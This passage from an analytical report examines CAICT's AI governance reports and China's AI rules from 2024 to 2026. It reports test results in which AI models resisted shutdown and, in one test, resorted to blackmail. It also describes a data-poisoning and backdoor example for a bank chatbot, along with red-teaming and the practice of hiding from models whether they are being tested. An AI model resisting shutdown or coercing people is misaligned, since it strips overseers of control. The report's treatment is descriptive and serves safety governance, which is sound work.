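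Once the rules were in force, CAICT helped companies follow them. In 2017 the website of the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, had accused recommendation algorithms of trapping readers in an "information cocoon". In March 2023 Wang presented engineering remedies for this, such as learning from what users dislike and recommending content outside their usual categories. For deep synthesis, Wang suggested a visible label to warn viewers and a hidden watermark that would let regulators trace a video to its source.

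## CAICT's later governance reports and Chinese rules, 2024 to 2026

CAICT appears never to have published a second edition of the 2020 white paper. Instead, it published new reports with different titles and readers, four of them between 2024 and October 2026. The closest in name is the 2024 AI Governance Blue Book (人工智能治理蓝皮书), whose Chinese title differs from the white paper's by one character.

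In the preface to its AI safety governance report of January 2026, CAICT names four earlier reports as its basis: the white paper on trustworthy AI (2021), the AI Safety Framework (2022), the blue book (2024) and the AI Risk Governance Report (December 2024). The list omits the 2020 white paper, which CAICT had still cited in 2022 for its model of shared governance. The January 2026 report repeats that model at the end without the citation. The omission suggests that CAICT's staff now trace their work to the 2021 white paper, though it doesn't mean that CAICT rejected its earlier advice.

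CAICT used the blue book and the 2021 white paper to describe what policymakers expect of AI governance, and the other two reports to describe the problems companies face. So the blue book probably belongs to the policy side of CAICT's research. This evidence doesn't establish whom the blue book's advice was for, or whether it still gave companies the leading role they had in 2020.

### Four steps for managing a risk

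CAICT's AI Risk Governance Report, written for organisations that supply AI technology or build products with it, calls companies the core actors in governing AI risks. It gives three reasons why industry should do more. First, laws take a long time to write, while the technology changes quickly. Second, regulators usually have authority only within their own borders, which AI products and open-source models cross. Third, a single product may combine data, models and software from many firms, which must share information for anyone to understand the whole system.

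In 2020, CAICT and AIIA proposed that companies be the main entities governing AI only in the near term. CAICT set no such time limit in 2024. By then, however, companies had to file their services and assess the services' security, and CAICT presented industry standards and tools as a complement to regulation.

The report's main advice is a procedure in four steps. Suppose that a company is building a customer-service chatbot for a bank, and that someone has planted false records in the training data it bought. This kind of attack is called data poisoning. CAICT's steps would apply roughly as follows:

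1. System governance. Before the project starts, the company sets up a risk team under a senior manager, with legal and security specialists. It vets the data supplier and agrees in the contract who is responsible for what.
2. Risk identification. The company monitors the data for anomalies. A "red team" plays the attacker and tries common triggers for hidden backdoors on the model. A "blue team" defends the system and searches the training data for poisoned records, using both software and human reviewers.
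3. Risk assessment. The company estimates how likely the records are to cause harm and how much harm they could do, including financial losses, legal penalties, damage to its reputation and effects on society. It then compares the risk with what it is prepared to accept. A risk far above that level is high priority, one near it is medium and one far below it is low.
4. Risk response. If the risk is high and the company can't fix the model soon, it postpones or cancels the launch. If cleaning the data would cheaply remove most of the danger, it does that and filters what goes into and comes out of the chatbot. It can accept a low risk and keep watching it, or buy insurance where the financial loss could be large but the effect on society small. Before launch, it checks whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

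The third step gives the company the most discretion. CAICT sets no figure for acceptable risk and says the acceptable level depends on the law, industry standards, social ethics, the company's resources and the setting. The chatbot's developer and the bank could therefore reach different conclusions about the same records, and the bank's customers would have no say. CAICT does recommend that companies bring in outside testers to monitor a model's safety after launch.

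CAICT also asked the government to encourage local experiments, build a national database of AI risks and write a standard for grading those risks by technical complexity and use. CAICT's nine categories from 2022 had not become such a standard. CAICT wanted industry bodies to connect engineers with policymakers and to turn the four steps into common standards.

Internationally, CAICT recommended that China work through the United Nations, the G20 and the BRICS group of emerging economies, and set up a platform for sharing information about AI risks. CAICT was already running the China-BRICS AI centre, which opened in July 2024, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the consultancy Concordia AI. That September, the head of CAICT's AI institute, Wei Kai, became deputy director of a new AI safety institute set up by the city of Beijing.

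### More detail and more doubts in 2026

CAICT also addressed the January 2026 report to companies, and it thanked Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and two state telecom operators, among others, for their help. The framework has "two horizontals", management and technology, and "three verticals", developing a model, deploying it and using it. A company is supposed to take both kinds of measure at each stage. During development, for instance, it vets data sources and tests the model with simulated attacks. When it deploys the model, it scans the surrounding software for weaknesses. Once the system is in use, it controls access, marks generated content and watches for incidents.

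CAICT was more open here about what companies cannot do. In large firms, AI safety often belongs to a single business unit, which struggles to coordinate the legal, research and IT departments. A firm that builds on another developer's model may know little about its training data and often can only add filters or outside sources of knowledge. CAICT also wrote that industry alone cannot deal with job losses or emotional dependence on chatbots. This qualifies the 2020 advice in an important way, because better company procedures would not solve these problems.

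The report also covers more extreme risks than the 2021 framework did. CAICT cited experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted being shut down in 7 of 100 runs. It also cited a safety test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, facing shutdown, resorted to blackmail 84 percent of the time. CAICT suggested several ways to look for such behaviour, including misleading a model about whether it is being tested, so that it can't behave well only during tests.

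Voluntary commitments had become easier to check since AIIA's 2019 draft pledge, which included no regular reporting. In December 2024, AIIA published AI safety commitments that CAICT had drafted, and by January 2026, 22 companies had signed them. In July 2025, 18 companies disclosed 43 examples of their work in areas such as risk management, data security and transparency. But the companies provided this information themselves, and CAICT proposed using tests and cooperation with third parties to verify the disclosures, which suggests that no one was yet checking them systematically.

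The safety benchmark that CAICT and AIIA developed with more than 30 organisations could help with this. It has over a million test items and covers more than 30 types of risk, from illegal content to data leaks. CAICT concedes that the industry has not agreed on test methods or measures, so results from different testers are hard to compare. CAICT is also leading work on an industry standard for how well organisations manage AI risks. The standard could give auditors something to check against, which the 2024 report did not provide.

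In 2022, CAICT proposed sorting AI systems by autonomy and risk, and it later described a similar scheme for finance. The scheme grades financial AI from L1 to L4 by autonomy and separately grades the task's risk by how closely it affects customers' money, the institution's own money and the market. These criteria are easier to apply than the general categories of 2022, though a bank would still have to decide how much market disruption counts as high risk.

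CAICT wrote the October 2026 report, whose title translates as *China's AI Industry Governance: Ideas, Practice and Significance*, with the China Institute of International Studies, the Foreign Ministry's think tank, to promote international exchange on AI rules. The report sets out China's values, institutions, priorities and experience in governing AI, and their significance for the world. It explains China's approach to foreigners, whereas in 2020 CAICT had surveyed foreign approaches while advising China. Because the report's stated aim is to describe Chinese practice rather than propose changes, it is a poor guide to what CAICT would like Chinese regulators to do next.

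### New rules and CAICT's part in them

In September 2024, the standards committee TC260 published the AI Safety Governance Framework, a technical document that does not bind companies. According to AI Safety in China, the committee separated risks inherent in the technology, such as flawed data, from those that arise when people use it. The committee listed the misuse of AI for biological weapons and the loss of control over AI among the risks, but proposed few technical measures against either.

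The second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework followed in September 2025. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares the first version to a declaration and the second to an instruction manual. The drafters listed over 30 measures for the research, deployment, operation and use of AI, such as keeping logs and being able to restore an earlier version of a model. They also explored ways to grade risks. CAICT had recommended this nine months earlier, but the CAC had been calling for graded supervision since 2021, so the resemblance to CAICT's recommendation is only general.

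According to the CAC's announcement, which Geopolitechs translated, China's national computer emergency response centre organised the drafting of the framework's second version under the CAC's guidance. AI institutions, research institutes and companies took part, but the CAC did not name them. CAICT may well have been among them, since its experts have sat on TC260 working groups. The framework may also have influenced CAICT's January 2026 report, whose three stages closely follow those in the framework, which had come out four months earlier.

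China also amended its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025. According to the legal directory Chambers, this was the first time a Chinese statute included provisions on the safe development of AI. The new Article 20 covers AI safety and development but is still far from a general AI law. It took effect with the rest of the amendment on 1 January 2026. CAICT experts contributed to the original Cybersecurity Law, but there is no similar record of their work on the amendment.

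Interim measures on human-like interactive AI services, such as AI companions, came into force on 15 July 2026. Xinhua describes their approach as "inclusive and prudent", with supervision that varies by type and grade. In January, CAICT had called the CAC's draft the first systematic rules for AI companionship. It advised companies to monitor how long people use a service and how emotionally involved they become, and to adjust the model's behaviour if they seem too dependent. CAICT was probably helping companies prepare for the rules rather than prompting the CAC to write them, since the draft was already public.

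Chinese officials write narrow rules for particular technologies or uses and rely on existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information for the rest. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* calls this a "small-incision" approach. In 2026 officials introduced or began to apply rules on AI agents, companion services, deep synthesis and the labelling of generated content. Science and Technology Daily also lists measures on facial recognition.

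CAICT reported that 252 generative AI services had completed filing as of November 2024. By the end of August 2026 the total was 1,112, according to Zhejiang Daily. Registration, a lighter procedure for products that use a model someone else has already filed, grew faster, from 57 products to 731. The firms that register these products are the ones CAICT found least able to inspect the models they depend on.

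The totals count the providers that went through the procedure and don't measure how safe their services are. Some providers failed to comply. Zhejiang Daily reports that officials ran campaigns against missing filings and registrations, poorly labelled content and the poisoning of AI data.

### How much of Chinese AI policy is binding

Liu Xiaoxiao and Yang Guoliang's study of Chinese policy texts gives a rough measure of how far the state had moved beyond voluntary rules. They searched the websites of the party leadership, the State Council and several ministries and regulators for documents issued between January 2017 and April 2024. Removing duplicates and less relevant documents left 42. They went through these by hand in two rounds, recording each document's type, the problems it dealt with and whom it addressed.

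| Type of document | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and regulations | 22 | 52.4% |
| Plans and policy opinions | 9 | 21.4% |
| Standards and norms | 6 | 14.3% |
| Principles and initiatives | 5 | 11.9% |

Liu and Yang base their conclusion that hard law dominates on these counts. They also found that companies had relatively little part in making policy. Data protection was by far the most common subject. The documents rarely addressed the people and organisations that use AI, who accounted for 10 of the 115 references to different groups.

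Some of these results depend on how Liu and Yang counted. A major statute and a short statement of principles each count as one document, and many of the laws concern data or networks in general. Because they searched government websites, they probably missed most company codes and industry pledges, which would make soft law look scarcer than it was. They also classified the 2021 ethical norms as a standard, although the norms work more like principles. Reclassifying them as principles would not change the overall picture, since standards and principles together make up only 11 of the 42 documents.

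Liu and Yang warn that relying too heavily on hard law could raise costs for companies and discourage innovation. The warning is plausible, but they counted documents and did not measure effects on costs or innovation. Liu also works at the China National Institute of Standardization, which has a natural interest in a larger role for standards.

The documents' dates are more useful for judging a path that relied first on companies. Only 5 of the 42 came out between 2017 and 2020, and 35 in the next three years, which fits the CAC's turn away from self-regulation from 2020. For generative AI, binding rules came before many of the voluntary measures. The interim measures took effect in August 2023, CAICT and AIIA launched their safety benchmark in April 2024, and AIIA published its safety commitments that December. Companies were then developing ways to manage and demonstrate safety within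 limits the state had already set.

Liu and Yang would allow some self-regulation in fast-moving fields such as generative AI, with regulators supervising experiments. For biometric identification and public surveillance, they want stricter laws, including criminal liability for data abuse and algorithmic discrimination. They also propose user committees with the right to object to automated decisions, a right not included in the four steps CAICT recommended in 2024.
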